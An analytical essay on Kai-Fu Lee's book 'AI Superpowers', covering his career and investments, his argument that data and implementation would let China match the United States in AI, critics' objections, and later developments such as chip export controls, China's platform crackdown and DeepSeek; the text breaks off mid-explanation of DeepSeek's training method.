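# Kai-Fu Lee's "AI Superpowers" (2018): the case that China would match Silicon Valley in AI, and how it has held up

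## The book, its author and its reception

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist turned venture capitalist, published *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* in September 2018. He argued that China would soon match or overtake the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). He believed that the main scientific breakthrough had already happened, and that the lead would now go to whoever applied it fastest and with the most data. The book sold well in the United States, and critics soon disagreed about whether Lee had described a rivalry or helped to stoke one.

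### Lee's career and his stake

Lee, who is from Taiwan and went to school in Tennessee, began his career as a researcher. He studied under the AI pioneer Raj Reddy at Carnegie Mellon University, where he built a speech recognition system for his doctoral thesis. ITPro's *AI expert claims 40% of jobs could be automated within 15 years* describes it as the first speaker-independent, continuous system, meaning that it could follow ordinary connected speech without first learning each speaker's voice. He went on to Apple and Silicon Graphics, and in 1998 became the first director of Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. According to a critical profile in The Wire China in January 2025, the lab became the country's most prestigious training ground for software engineers.

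Google then hired him to run its Chinese business. Microsoft sued, and the companies settled. By Lee's account, Google's share of the Chinese market rose from 9 to 24 percent during his tenure. He resigned in September 2009, four months before Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, which effectively ended the business. Within three days of resigning, he had announced $115 million for a Beijing investment firm, now called Sinovation Ventures.

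Through his firm, Sinovation, Lee stands to earn money if his forecast comes true, and probably also if enough other investors believe it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations soon after the book's publication, he described Sinovation as "basically investing exclusively in China", with AI as its biggest area. Before the book came out, he told a conference that half of the firm's $1.3 billion of investments had gone into AI, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. By 2025 Sinovation managed $3 billion. The Wire China reports that many of its investors are Chinese government bodies, including the Xiamen city finance bureau, which put in roughly $68 million.

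He was mostly open about this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience about his investments in dishwashing robots, fruit pickers and a lending app, and added that the companies he funds "sold a lot more" after Beijing published its AI plan. He was less careful in *Tech Companies Should Stop Pretending A.I. Won't Destroy Jobs*, an essay from before the book. Its evidence for China's rise includes the face-recognition start-up Face++, whose engineers had beaten teams from Google, Microsoft and Facebook in three computer-vision contests. The essay doesn't mention that Face++ is the best-known product of Megvii, a company that Sinovation had backed since 2013.

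His stake has since grown. In March 2023 Lee founded 01.AI, a Beijing company, to build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. By July 2026 it had stopped building its own models and was selling business software built around other developers' models, and it was aiming for a Hong Kong share listing, according to *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, state-backed investors put hundreds of millions of yuan into the company, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026).

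### Deep learning, AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

The breakthrough Lee had in mind is deep learning. A deep-learning system is a network of simple units arranged in many layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes on a number based on the total. To train the network, engineers give it examples with known answers, measure the error in its output and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce that error. They don't write rules for it to follow. With older methods, as Lee explained to the Council on Foreign Relations, an engineer building a system to judge loans had to decide in advance that income mattered and hair colour did not. A deep network can take in all the available data and learn which factors matter. One lender's system found a slight correlation between the battery level of an applicant's phone and repayment.

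In *The Four Waves of A.I.*, an essay adapted from the book, Lee stressed that deep learning in 2018 needed huge sets of labelled data and that each system worked only in a single, clearly defined domain. Because of the need for data, he saw competition in AI as competition for data. The restriction to single domains let him set aside human-level AI, which he thought was "dozens of big breakthroughs" away.

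The book opens with AlphaGo, a deep-learning program for the board game Go built by DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought in 2014. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, while more than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, a 19-year-old from China who was then the world's best player. Kai-Fu Lee calls these matches China's "Sputnik Moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that frightened the United States into the space race.

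Less than two months after Ke Jie's last defeat, the State Council, China's central government, issued a national AI plan. It set benchmarks for 2020 and 2025 and projected that by 2030 China would be the world's centre of AI innovation, leading in theory, technology and application. In 2017 Chinese start-ups also took 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI, passing the United States for the first time. Lee presents the defeat as a cause of both. He was well placed to judge the mood among founders and investors, since he watched it from his office in Beijing's technology district. The link to the plan is weaker, because a government can hardly draft a thirteen-year national strategy in eight weeks. If either match prompted the plan, the 2016 one is more likely.

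### The argument in outline

Lee's case starts from two shifts. The first is from an "age of discovery" to an "age of implementation". The United States led while researchers were still making the basic breakthroughs, because it had the best researchers. Once the algorithms are widely known, the advantage passes to people who can turn them into working products. The second shift is from an "age of expertise" to an "age of data". Lee holds that past a certain threshold of engineering skill and computing power, more data improves a product more than better scientists do.

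Both shifts favour a country with the right ingredients, and Lee lists four that China has:

- data, from more internet users than any other country, who also do more of their daily business by phone
- entrepreneurs hardened by a brutal home market
- a large supply of competent AI engineers, if few of the very best
- a government that wants the technology in use.

Lee sorts AI applications into four overlapping waves. Internet AI learns from clicks and purchases what to recommend and advertise. Business AI mines the records that banks, hospitals and other organisations already hold. Perception AI uses cameras, microphones and other sensors to recognise faces and speech. Autonomous AI controls machines that move and handle objects, such as self-driving cars and robots. Lee estimates how China and the United States compare in each wave, and expects both to finish far ahead of every other country.

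Lee's claim is weaker than its reputation. In the pre-book essay, he gave China "at least a 50/50 chance of winning the race", and in the book he wrote that China will "soon match or even overtake" the United States. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that China was already ahead in making money from AI but "still substantially behind" in the technology. He also said that his premise that there would be no second breakthrough like deep learning "may very well be wrong". Others left out such qualifications. Chandler (2018) opened a friendly review in Fortune, *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, by stating flatly that China would overtake the United States within a decade.

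From the sixth of its nine chapters, the book turns to jobs. Lee forecasts that AI will be technically able to do 40 to 50 percent of the jobs in the United States. McGregor, in *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*, gives the time frame as fifteen years, while a review by AI and Faith gives it as ten to twenty. The book uses both, and they are compatible. Both reviews point out that Lee expects actual losses to be smaller than what is technically possible. The figure changed in interviews, and in one for the television programme 60 Minutes it became 40 percent of the world's jobs, as Reisinger (2019) reported in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*. Treatment for lymphoma had persuaded Lee that he had overvalued work, so he proposes taxing the winners of the AI economy heavily and paying people for care and other socially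 useful activity. Who wins matters less to him than what mass unemployment would do to both countries, which is why IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* called the book "something of a bait and switch".

### Reception

The book reached number six on the New York Times bestseller list, and US senators "devoured advance galleys", according to The Wire China. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, picked it for Politico's reading list that year. The AI Superpowers website carries more than two dozen endorsements, including those of Yann LeCun, then the head of Facebook's AI research, and the former Secretary of State George Shultz. Some come from people with ties to Lee, such as Reddy, his doctoral supervisor, and John Sculley, who ran Apple when Lee worked there. Not all of them endorse the forecast about China. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft,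 praised Lee's "smart analysis on human-AI coexistence", the subject of the later chapters.

Reviewers tended to like part of the book, but they differed on which part. The economist Robert Atkinson thought it was really two books, one on American and Chinese companies and one on jobs. According to a summary by ITIF, the technology-policy think tank he founded, he found the first accessible and informative. The second confirmed his belief that computer scientists should leave economics to economists, and he classed it with the Luddite arguments then gaining ground in the West. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 review for Foreign Affairs, the AI-policy researchers Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding called Lee's treatment of the Chinese technology sector and of AI's social effects "excellent", but found the chapters on the contest between the two countries the weakest. They doubted that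 research had stopped mattering, that Chinese data would be useful beyond the purposes it was gathered for, and that Beijing's big technology programmes deliver what they promise.

The Wire China's profile criticizes Lee as well as his forecast. It calls the book "ghost-written" and recounts how Lee, once a prominent critic of censorship with about 52 million followers on the Chinese social network Weibo, turned apolitical after the authorities began to act against outspoken accounts in 2013. One anonymous acquaintance says that the head of China's internet regulator threatened Lee and others at a dinner that year. Lee confirms that he was there but denies that description of the meeting. This history matters at least as much as his investments when judging what he writes about the Chinese state.

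According to the profile, the world Lee foresaw had "not yet come to pass", and China's AI sector was, by one estimate, a quarter the size of America's. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, joked that Lee could hardly announce a coming superpower and then take it back. Within days of the profile, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which caused renewed alarm in Washington. DeepSeek did more than any other company to revive Lee's thesis, but on Stanciuc's account its success also led him to pull his own company out of the model race.

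### The dispute over the "AI race"

Zwetsloot and colleagues also wrote that by overstating China's strength, Lee risked feeding a zero-sum view of AI in politics, "whether he likes it or not". In that view, any gain for one country is a loss for the other. They pointed to the book's title and tone, and to the headlines that followed. The Economist's headline was "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail."

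In his final chapter, Lee warns that talk of an AI race could undermine gains that both countries might share. He writes that the technology's value "lies not in destruction but in creation", and he wants readers to think of the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs rather than an arms race. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, praised the book's "careful dissection of why US vs China is not a zero-sum game". Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that the two countries' internet industries were so separate that a Chinese company selling to Chinese customers takes nothing from an American one. This argument works for the two home markets but less well for the rest of the world, where, as Chandler notes, Lee pictured companies from the two countries taking the profits and leaving little for everyone else.

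Zwetsloot and colleagues thought Lee's closing warning was "too little, too late", and they have a point. The first chapter is titled "China's Sputnik Moment", and Lee doesn't ask readers to stop thinking about a race until late in the book.

It is unclear whether the book changed much in Washington. GovAI's survey report *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (January 2019) cites it as an example of the stories that could have shaped Americans' beliefs about Chinese AI, but leaves that link for future research to test. The chronology suggests that any effect was not large, since talk of an AI race predates the book. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, was already warning in 2017 that China would dominate the industry by 2030. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh presented *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), which analyses the risks of race rhetoric, at a conference months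 before the book appeared, and CNAS published *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* in April 2018. When the book had been on sale for under eight weeks, Zwetsloot and colleagues found more than 50,000 Google results for "AI arms race", up from fewer than 300 before 2016.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer account that does not mention Lee, traces American fear of Chinese AI to the State Council's 2017 plan and describes how people with their own interests used that fear. OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate in 2018, used Chinese competition as an argument against restricting innovation at home. Defence contractors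 used it to ask for larger budgets.

The race that came to drive American policy also differed from the one Lee described. According to Transformer, officials in the Biden administration came to fear that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain lasting dominance, so they restricted China's supply of advanced chips. Lee wrote in 2018 that there was no known engineering path to such a system. He compared AI to electricity, and Transformer describes Beijing's thinking in similar terms.

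## Why Lee thought data would matter more than discovery

Lee develops the comparison with electricity in detail. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *AI Superpowers Quotes* page, he lists what electrification needed a century ago: fossil fuels to generate power, entrepreneurs to build businesses on it, electrical engineers, and a government willing to support the infrastructure. Businesses could sell lamps without having to rediscover electricity. Lee's four ingredients for AI match those for electrification one for one, with data as the fuel.

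### One breakthrough, many products

In *We Are Here To Create*, a talk given six months before the book came out, Lee (2018) counted only one innovation on the scale of deep learning in sixty years of AI research, and concluded that nobody could forecast the next one. Applications were multiplying fast, but they all used the same mature technology, and he expected the growth to stop once people had built them all. Scientists were free to look for something better, but in the meantime investors and founders had plenty of easy opportunities to pursue.

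Lee's own history of the field fits this count rather badly. When he was at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s, Geoff Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, was working on neural networks across the corridor. Lee says most of the technology already existed, but there was too little training data and computing power to make it work. Google's banks of parallel machines and Nvidia's graphics processors later supplied the computing power. By this account, deep learning took decades to mature and needed chips as well as data.

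Much of the argument also depends on each AI system being limited to a single domain. Lee's examples include AlphaGo, which couldn't play chess, and a loan-approval program, which couldn't decide how to invest money. If every task needs its own system, trained on its own examples, then the value of AI lies in thousands of separate products, and the company with the most records of a task should build the best product for it. A general system would weaken this argument, but Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations audience he was "pretty confident" that machines would not reach human intelligence within twenty years.

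He also thought nobody could protect a lead by keeping methods secret. He told IEEE Spectrum that the algorithms were common knowledge and that college students were using them to start companies.

Lee argues that AI has shifted to an age of data, in which having more data gives one company an edge over another with the same methods. His reason is that talent brings diminishing returns, so an average engineer with far more data can beat the world's leading experts. The lead then widens, because a better product attracts more users, who generate more data, which improves the product again.

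Lee acknowledged that his argument depended on no other technology as disruptive as deep learning coming along. If one did, he told the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States would probably lead again, and he advised Americans to prepare for it by funding more fundamental research. He said companies had hired away the academics who liked tuning existing systems, while those who stayed in academia were looking for the next big thing. Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* reports a talk in which he said that "without big breakthroughs" the United States would find it hard to stay ahead.

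### WeChat against Google

That leaves the claim that China has the data. "China is the new Saudi Arabia", Lee wrote, and at Stanford he made it the new OPEC. When IEEE Spectrum asked whether Tencent, the company behind the app WeChat, really had more data than Google, he offered three ways to measure it:

- **Number of users.** Google was probably ahead, he conceded, because it operates worldwide.
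- **Uniformity.** Data is worth more when it comes from people with the same language, habits and payment methods. What Google learns in Estonia may not help it in India.
- **Depth per user.** The average Chinese internet user spent half of their online time in WeChat, which did the work of sixteen American services, from Facebook and PayPal to Uber.

Lee relies most on the depth of China's data, meaning the detail it gives about each user. He writes that Chinese internet companies record where users are "every second of the day", how they commute and where they buy groceries and beer (quoted in Coyne 2020, *China's oceans of everyday data*). The book cites estimates that China led the United States by ten to one in food deliveries, fifty to one in spending on mobile payments and three hundred to one in rides on shared bikes.

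At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee estimated that a Chinese company had roughly ten times the data of an equivalent American one, because it had three to four times the users and three to four times the depth of data on each. This is hard to reconcile with what he told IEEE Spectrum. The lead in users exists only if the American company has no customers abroad. According to MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), WeChat had 1.1 billion users and Facebook had 2.3 billion. Using those figures in Lee's formula reduces the tenfold advantage to less than twofold.

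### The objections of the time

Zwetsloot and colleagues rejected the premise that deep learning was a single breakthrough. They wrote that researchers laid its foundations decades ago and that others then improved it through small and medium-sized innovations, which were still continuing in 2018. They therefore expected laboratories that did fundamental research to keep finding things that "profit-hungry entrepreneurs" could not. *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, also attributes the latest advances to "decades of refinements". Lee gave much the same history in a March 2018 talk but drew the opposite lesson from it.

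Zwetsloot and colleagues also disliked the comparison of data with oil. Oil will run almost any engine, but a record of which news stories Chinese readers click on mainly helps to predict what those readers will click on next. The researchers granted China a lasting lead in that sort of product and in recognising faces on street cameras, but saw no reason why the lead should carry over to, say, military power.

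CSET's *Messier than Oil* examines the military case and argues that raw totals of data are misleading, because the advantage in any application goes to the country that first has the relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. Commercial data transfers poorly to weapons, which need data from the environments where they will operate. Lee was writing about commercial products and could reply that he never claimed their data would give China a military advantage, although the phrase "New World Order" in his subtitle suggests a broader argument.

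The economist Preston McAfee, in *Review of AI Superpowers*, pointed out a contradiction in Lee's argument. Lee says American internet companies failed in China because the market is too unusual for outsiders. If so, McAfee argued, data from that market will be "next to useless" for services anywhere else. McAfee, who had worked for Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, also doubted the value of the payment records. Visa handled transactions on a scale similar to WeChat Pay's, and two companies held nearly all the Chinese data, so others could get little out of it. According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, insiders said that bureaucratic and technical hurdles kept even Tencent from combining data from its own departments.

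Matt Sheehan, who wrote the MacroPolo paper, made the most useful criticism because he replaced the question of who has more data with five narrower ones. He judged one a tie and gave two to each country, according to the South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*

| Dimension | Ahead in 2019 | Sheehan's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Tie | China has the bigger home market, but American giants draw most of their users from abroad |
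| Depth | China | Phones record meals, bike trips and appointments as well as online behaviour |
| Quality | United States | Records are more accurate, and more of them are in consistent digital form |
| Diversity | United States | Users span more languages, ethnic groups and nationalities |
| Access | China | Cities give private firms data from cameras and other sensors in public spaces |

Sheehan called this a "relatively subjective" snapshot and didn't try to weigh the five against each other. His closing warning, that user data could lose value while advanced chips and research talent gained it if methods like AlphaGo Zero's spread, has held up best. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Ke Jie, had learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games.

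### Language models and the cost of computing

User data did lose much of its importance, though mostly for a different reason. In June 2017, about two weeks after Ke Jie's last game, *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by researchers at Google, introduced a network design called the transformer. It processes all the words of a passage at once and learns how strongly each should affect the interpretation of the others. The design suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. It led to large language models, which developers train to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. The same model can then translate, summarise, write software and answer legal questions.

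The research result that undid Lee's premise about single domains was already fifteen months old when his book came out. The new systems also learned from web pages, books and published code, which are open to anyone who can collect them, and far more of the web is in English than in Chinese. Tencent's records of grocery purchases are little help in teaching a model to write software.

Lee could fairly argue that the transformer is still deep learning, not a second breakthrough. If so, Zwetsloot and colleagues were right that research within deep learning would continue to decide who leads. If the transformer does count as a second breakthrough, Lee's own caveat applies, and the United States took the lead as he had said it would after such a breakthrough.

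Lee was right that more data would keep helping. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained a model with 70 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights) on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It beat an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. The two models took about the same amount of computing to train.

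But every extra token has to pass through the network, and that costs computing. A standard rule of thumb gives the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For the DeepMind model this gives

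6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations.

Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time, could do at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ of these operations per second. If it ran at 40 percent of that speed in practice, one chip would have needed about 160 years, and a thousand chips about two months.

Hoffmann and colleagues also found that a model's parameters and training tokens should grow in proportion. Doubling the model's size therefore means doubling the training text, which takes four times as much computing. Lee argues in the book that once a company has enough computing power, data becomes the deciding factor. For language models, the amount that counts as enough keeps rising, and a company that can't get the chips can't use the extra data.

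The formula still gives a good first estimate of the computation this stage of training requires, but developers have changed the values they put into it. Many train small models on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users. Others build networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, which cuts the number of operations by a factor of about 18 compared with using them all.

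Since 2024, developers have also used more computing power for steps the formula leaves out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Once trained, models also reason at length before they answer. Both steps require many chips, and neither depends much on the consumer records Lee had in mind.

### Export controls and Lee's second thoughts

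In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines for making them. Lee played this down at first. In April 2023 he said that a company could replace a high-end chip with several mid-range ones or a large number of low-end ones and get "roughly the same outcome" unless it needed results instantly. He mentioned no such problem for training AI. He had a point, because the sum above comes out the same whichever chips are used. But thousands of slower chips use more electricity and must keep exchanging results, which slows them down further. Lee also had a stake in the answer, as an investor in twelve Chinese semiconductor companies.

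In the same interview he stood by the claim that data is the new oil, but conceded that China's internet giants could no longer do whatever they wanted. Regulators had stopped the biggest apps from buying up or crushing smaller rivals. Since November 2021, the Personal Information Protection Law has required companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and has allowed fines of up to 5 percent of a year's turnover. Lee still saw an advantage in some fields, such as healthcare. Beijing has also tried to get data circulating. China was the first country to set up official markets for it, according to DataGovHub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China’s AI Strategy*.

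A year later he was less confident. In May 2024 he said that China had not yet had its "ChatGPT moment" because none of its chatbots had been good enough. *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024) also describes how Lee's company 01.AI got its chips. The company had stockpiled Nvidia processors when a ban looked likely, obtained more of the high-end H100 from Alibaba, and filled the gaps with the slower H800. This suggests that Lee didn't think low-end chips would be enough. He expected to be "steps behind" when OpenAI released GPT-5, and said that 01.AI would concentrate on making AI affordable.

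China's share of the world's computing power stayed small. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found about 75 percent of the capacity in its dataset in the United States and 15 percent in China. The early-2025 figures cover only a fraction of the world's machines and may miss some that Chinese owners did not disclose. U.S. export rules have also changed. In October 2023 Washington closed the loophole that had let Nvidia sell its H800 chip to China, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

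Chinese developers have stayed surprisingly close with, on that count, a fifth of the American capacity. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that their best models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In November 2026 Lee put the gap between Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the leading American models at six to twelve months (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*). *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) put the United States ahead in models and research in September, but cited experts and a Stanford report suggesting that China was erasing the lead. Samm Sacks, who had called China's data advantage a "myth" in 2019, told Chan and Castillo that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

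The United States was ahead before the export controls began, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the gap. They have not kept Chinese models years behind. Lee credits them with pushing Chinese developers to do more with less, but he also calls it a misconception that they are the main reason Chinese models are cheaper. He told Fortune that Chinese companies are just more frugal. In 2024, however, he had explained his own company's thrift by saying that "necessity is the mother of invention".

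The closeness of the race supports one of Lee's premises, that knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly. It gives much weaker support to his claim about data, since Chinese developers caught up in models that learn mainly from public text. Lee's view of research has changed considerably. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2018 that the best way to improve an AI product was to get more data, rather than to "hire three brilliant scientists". In November 2026 he said that the United States was "way ahead" on breakthroughs, and that American companies had good reasons to spend so much, including attracting the world's best researchers and giving them enough computing power to experiment.

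## Entrepreneurs, engineers and the state

In November 2026, Lee conceded that the United States led on breakthroughs but added that nobody should doubt Chinese companies' "ability to find a way to make money", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. This claim is the oldest part of his case and the part his critics attacked least. He based it on watching Chinese internet founders compete fiercely in the 2000s and early 2010s, before most of them used deep learning.

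### Meituan and the group-buying war

In 1996 only 0.2 percent of people in China were online. Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that founders there copied American products because they had nowhere else to learn. Some never got past copying, but others improved on the originals and eventually built businesses with no American model. Lee told Elstrom (2018), in *The race for AI supremacy*, that copying was "the best training ever".

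Lee thinks intellectual property law and a distaste for imitators let some Silicon Valley companies "coast on the basis of one original idea or lucky break" (quoted by Zwetsloot and colleagues). In China, rivals will copy any feature that works, so a founder has to win by moving faster, keeping costs lower, or owning something physical that is slow and expensive to reproduce.

Lee's favourite example is Wang Xing, who had cloned Facebook and Twitter before he launched Meituan in 2010. Meituan copied Groupon, the American site that sold discount vouchers once enough buyers had signed up. Thousands of other Chinese founders had the same idea. Groupon entered China in partnership with Tencent and did badly. Because anyone could copy a voucher site, most competitors spent their investors' money heavily on advertising and discounts. Wang held back on advertising and worked on the software that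 merchants used. Lee sums up the strategy with an old saying, "Build high walls, store up grain", meaning that Wang built a better product and conserved his venture funding.

In 2015 Meituan merged with Dianping, which had begun as a restaurant review site much like Yelp. Yelp had also tried delivery, but it relied mostly on restaurants' own staff and then went back to reviews. The Chinese company hired tens of thousands of riders and wrote software to fit in as many deliveries as possible. Lee told Elstrom that hot food arrived in 20 or 30 minutes and that each delivery cost well under a dollar. He thought American companies preferred to collect "rents from their software platforms" and leave such messy work to others.

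This explains well why American internet companies lost in China, but it is less clear that the survivors are safe. Meituan's network of delivery riders had kept out start-ups, but it did not keep out Alibaba and the retailer JD.com, which had ample cash. In 2025 they used heavy subsidies to compete with Meituan's delivery business, and Meituan lost 18.6 billion yuan (about $2.6 billion) in a single quarter. The economist Huang Yiping, in The East is Read's *Huang Yiping*, says that selling at a loss can make sense for each company when there is too much supply, but that business models which squeeze their partners are unlikely to last.

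### Many engineers, few geniuses

Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that, by his rough estimate, Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one among perhaps a thousand AI "super experts". China was slightly ahead among a hundred thousand regular experts and far ahead among a million "mini-experts". He put this down partly to schooling, saying that American students study what they love while Chinese students choose fields that pay well, as AI did. In his view, China therefore had the engineers "to build AI products, but not to disrupt AI".

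He thought that was enough because the experts share their work freely. In a podcast interview published by Jiqizhixin (2018), a Chinese AI news site, he said researchers publish eagerly to win academic credit. He added that machine-learning code is short, so others can rebuild a system quickly once they know the algorithm, and that one powerful server with a couple of graphics chips would handle most applications.

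Lee also named the exception in that interview, saying that if Google made a breakthrough and chose not to publish it, it might be able to build products that nobody else could replicate. This is roughly what happened with large language models. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it, and other American developers also became more secretive. Developers could also no longer do much with a couple of graphics chips.

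However, Lee was too pessimistic about Chinese research. He expected China's universities to need fifty years of slow progress to catch up. In January 2025 The Wire China reported that China accounted for 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers, up from 29 percent in 2019. That figure counts researchers by where they took their first degrees, and many of them then moved to the United States. Even so, the pool of elite researchers Chinese companies could hire from had grown much faster than Lee expected.

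### Central goals and local money

Lee thinks Beijing directs less than is usually assumed. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that central plans mostly set a tone. Local governments then spend their own money, each trying something different. McGregor says the Party presses them to "out-incubate each other".

Lee's main example is a campaign for "mass entrepreneurship" in the mid-2010s. Cities built incubators and start-up accelerators, though Lee thought most of the accelerators failed. "Guiding funds" did better. A local government puts money into a private venture fund and lets the fund's managers choose the companies. It also gives up part of its own profit to the managers, so they earn more if they choose well. Lee valued the change in attitudes to start-ups even more. He used to wine and dine the parents and fiancées of people he wanted to hire, to persuade them that a start-up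 was a respectable place to work, but five years later he no longer had to.

The 2017 AI plan worked in a similar way. As far as Lee knew, it came with no central funding, but banks that read it became more willing to buy AI software. Governments also pay for what companies can't. Lee described a highway in Zhejiang province with sensors that communicate with cars, and a new city the size of Chicago with separate levels for cars and pedestrians. He compared these projects to Eisenhower's interstate highways. In a New York Times essay quoted in WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018), he wrote that hospitals may need agreements to share patient data before AI can spot cancer earlier.

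He calls the whole approach "techno-utilitarian". Officials let companies try an unproven technology on a limited scale and, if it works, go further, even into legal grey areas. The example he gave Elstrom was the decision to let Alibaba and Tencent into payments. The approach also accepts waste. American politics "aggressively punishes missteps or waste", Lee writes, while China's rewards investment and adoption.

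Zwetsloot and colleagues thought this far too optimistic. They pointed to a $150 billion semiconductor fund that analysts had cited as proof of China's strength. It had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017. They added that big state projects have often drawn money away from good laboratories and towards politically connected ones. Lee had already responded to this kind of objection in the book, where he calls the system "highly inefficient and extraordinarily effective". He thinks the waste is worth it if a programme still creates an industry.

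The $150 billion figure is a slightly unfair comparison, because it was closer to a target for chip investment of every kind. The national fund's first round raised about 139 billion yuan, a little over $20 billion. Later rounds took the total to nearly 690 billion yuan, so the shortage of money was temporary, but waste persisted. A chip factory project in Wuhan failed before it made anything, and in 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several of the fund's managers.

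The chip programme also produced results. The Wire China reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, made advanced 5-nanometre chips for Huawei on older machines that export controls didn't cover. But Lee described working with Chinese chips at his own company as "not fun". By his standard the programme may yet pay off, although after a decade of spending Chinese developers still badly wanted Nvidia's products. Similarly, DigiChina's *Debating China's AI Path* found that two years after the AI plan was published, China had made little significant progress in basic research, algorithms or core components.

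### The platform crackdown

Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2018 that Beijing had not enforced its antitrust laws "all that much", and that competition had kept monopolies in check instead. Alipay seemed to have a monopoly on payments until WeChat took 40 percent of the market by giving away money.

From late 2020 the state took over that job. In November it stopped what would have been the largest share listing in history, that of Alipay's owner, Ant Group, days after the Alibaba founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulators. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform, and in October they fined Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for the same practice. They also removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores just after it listed in New York, and later fined it about 8 billion yuan.

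This hurts Lee's argument more than a general complaint about regulation would, because the campaign hit both payments, his model of techno-utilitarian tolerance, and Meituan, his model company. A company that grows in a legal grey area depends on officials continuing to tolerate it. In July 2021, during the campaign, Lee still argued that fear of new competitors kept Chinese giants honest, though he allowed that regulation was sometimes necessary, according to MIT IDE. The University of Hong Kong's *Will China Become a Deep Tech Superpower?* (2022) describes a talk a year later in which he still counted "unprecedented government support" among the country's strengths.

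*The Race for Global Domination in AI* reports that officials' distrust of private enterprise scared off venture capitalists, so Chinese AI companies could not raise money as easily as American ones. American restrictions on investing in China made this worse. By February 2025, Xi Jinping was publicly courting private business again, at a meeting attended by Jack Ma and by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek.

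### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's shares lost nearly $600 billion of their value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips. DeepSeek fits Lee's theory rather badly, although people often treat it as proof that he was right.

DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund in Hangzhou, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips for trading research before the export controls. When R1 came out, DeepSeek had no outside venture investors. It also wasn't one of the five companies that Beijing had designated as national AI champions, which the Belfer Center lists as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. Liang had said in a 2024 interview that Chinese companies were used to taking other people's inventions and making money from applications. He wanted DeepSeek to reach the technical frontier rather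 than make a quick profit. He hired mainly young graduates of China's best universities. Lee had predicted that the engineers would be young, but DeepSeek's were a small and highly selected group.

Some of DeepSeek's work was very skilled implementation. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million. That figure assumes 2.788 million chip-hours rented at $2 an hour. It excludes salaries and all the earlier experiments, so developing the model cost more.

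The training of R1 was closer to research. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, but it hadn't published the method. DeepSeek's version has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and scores each one automatically. It then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

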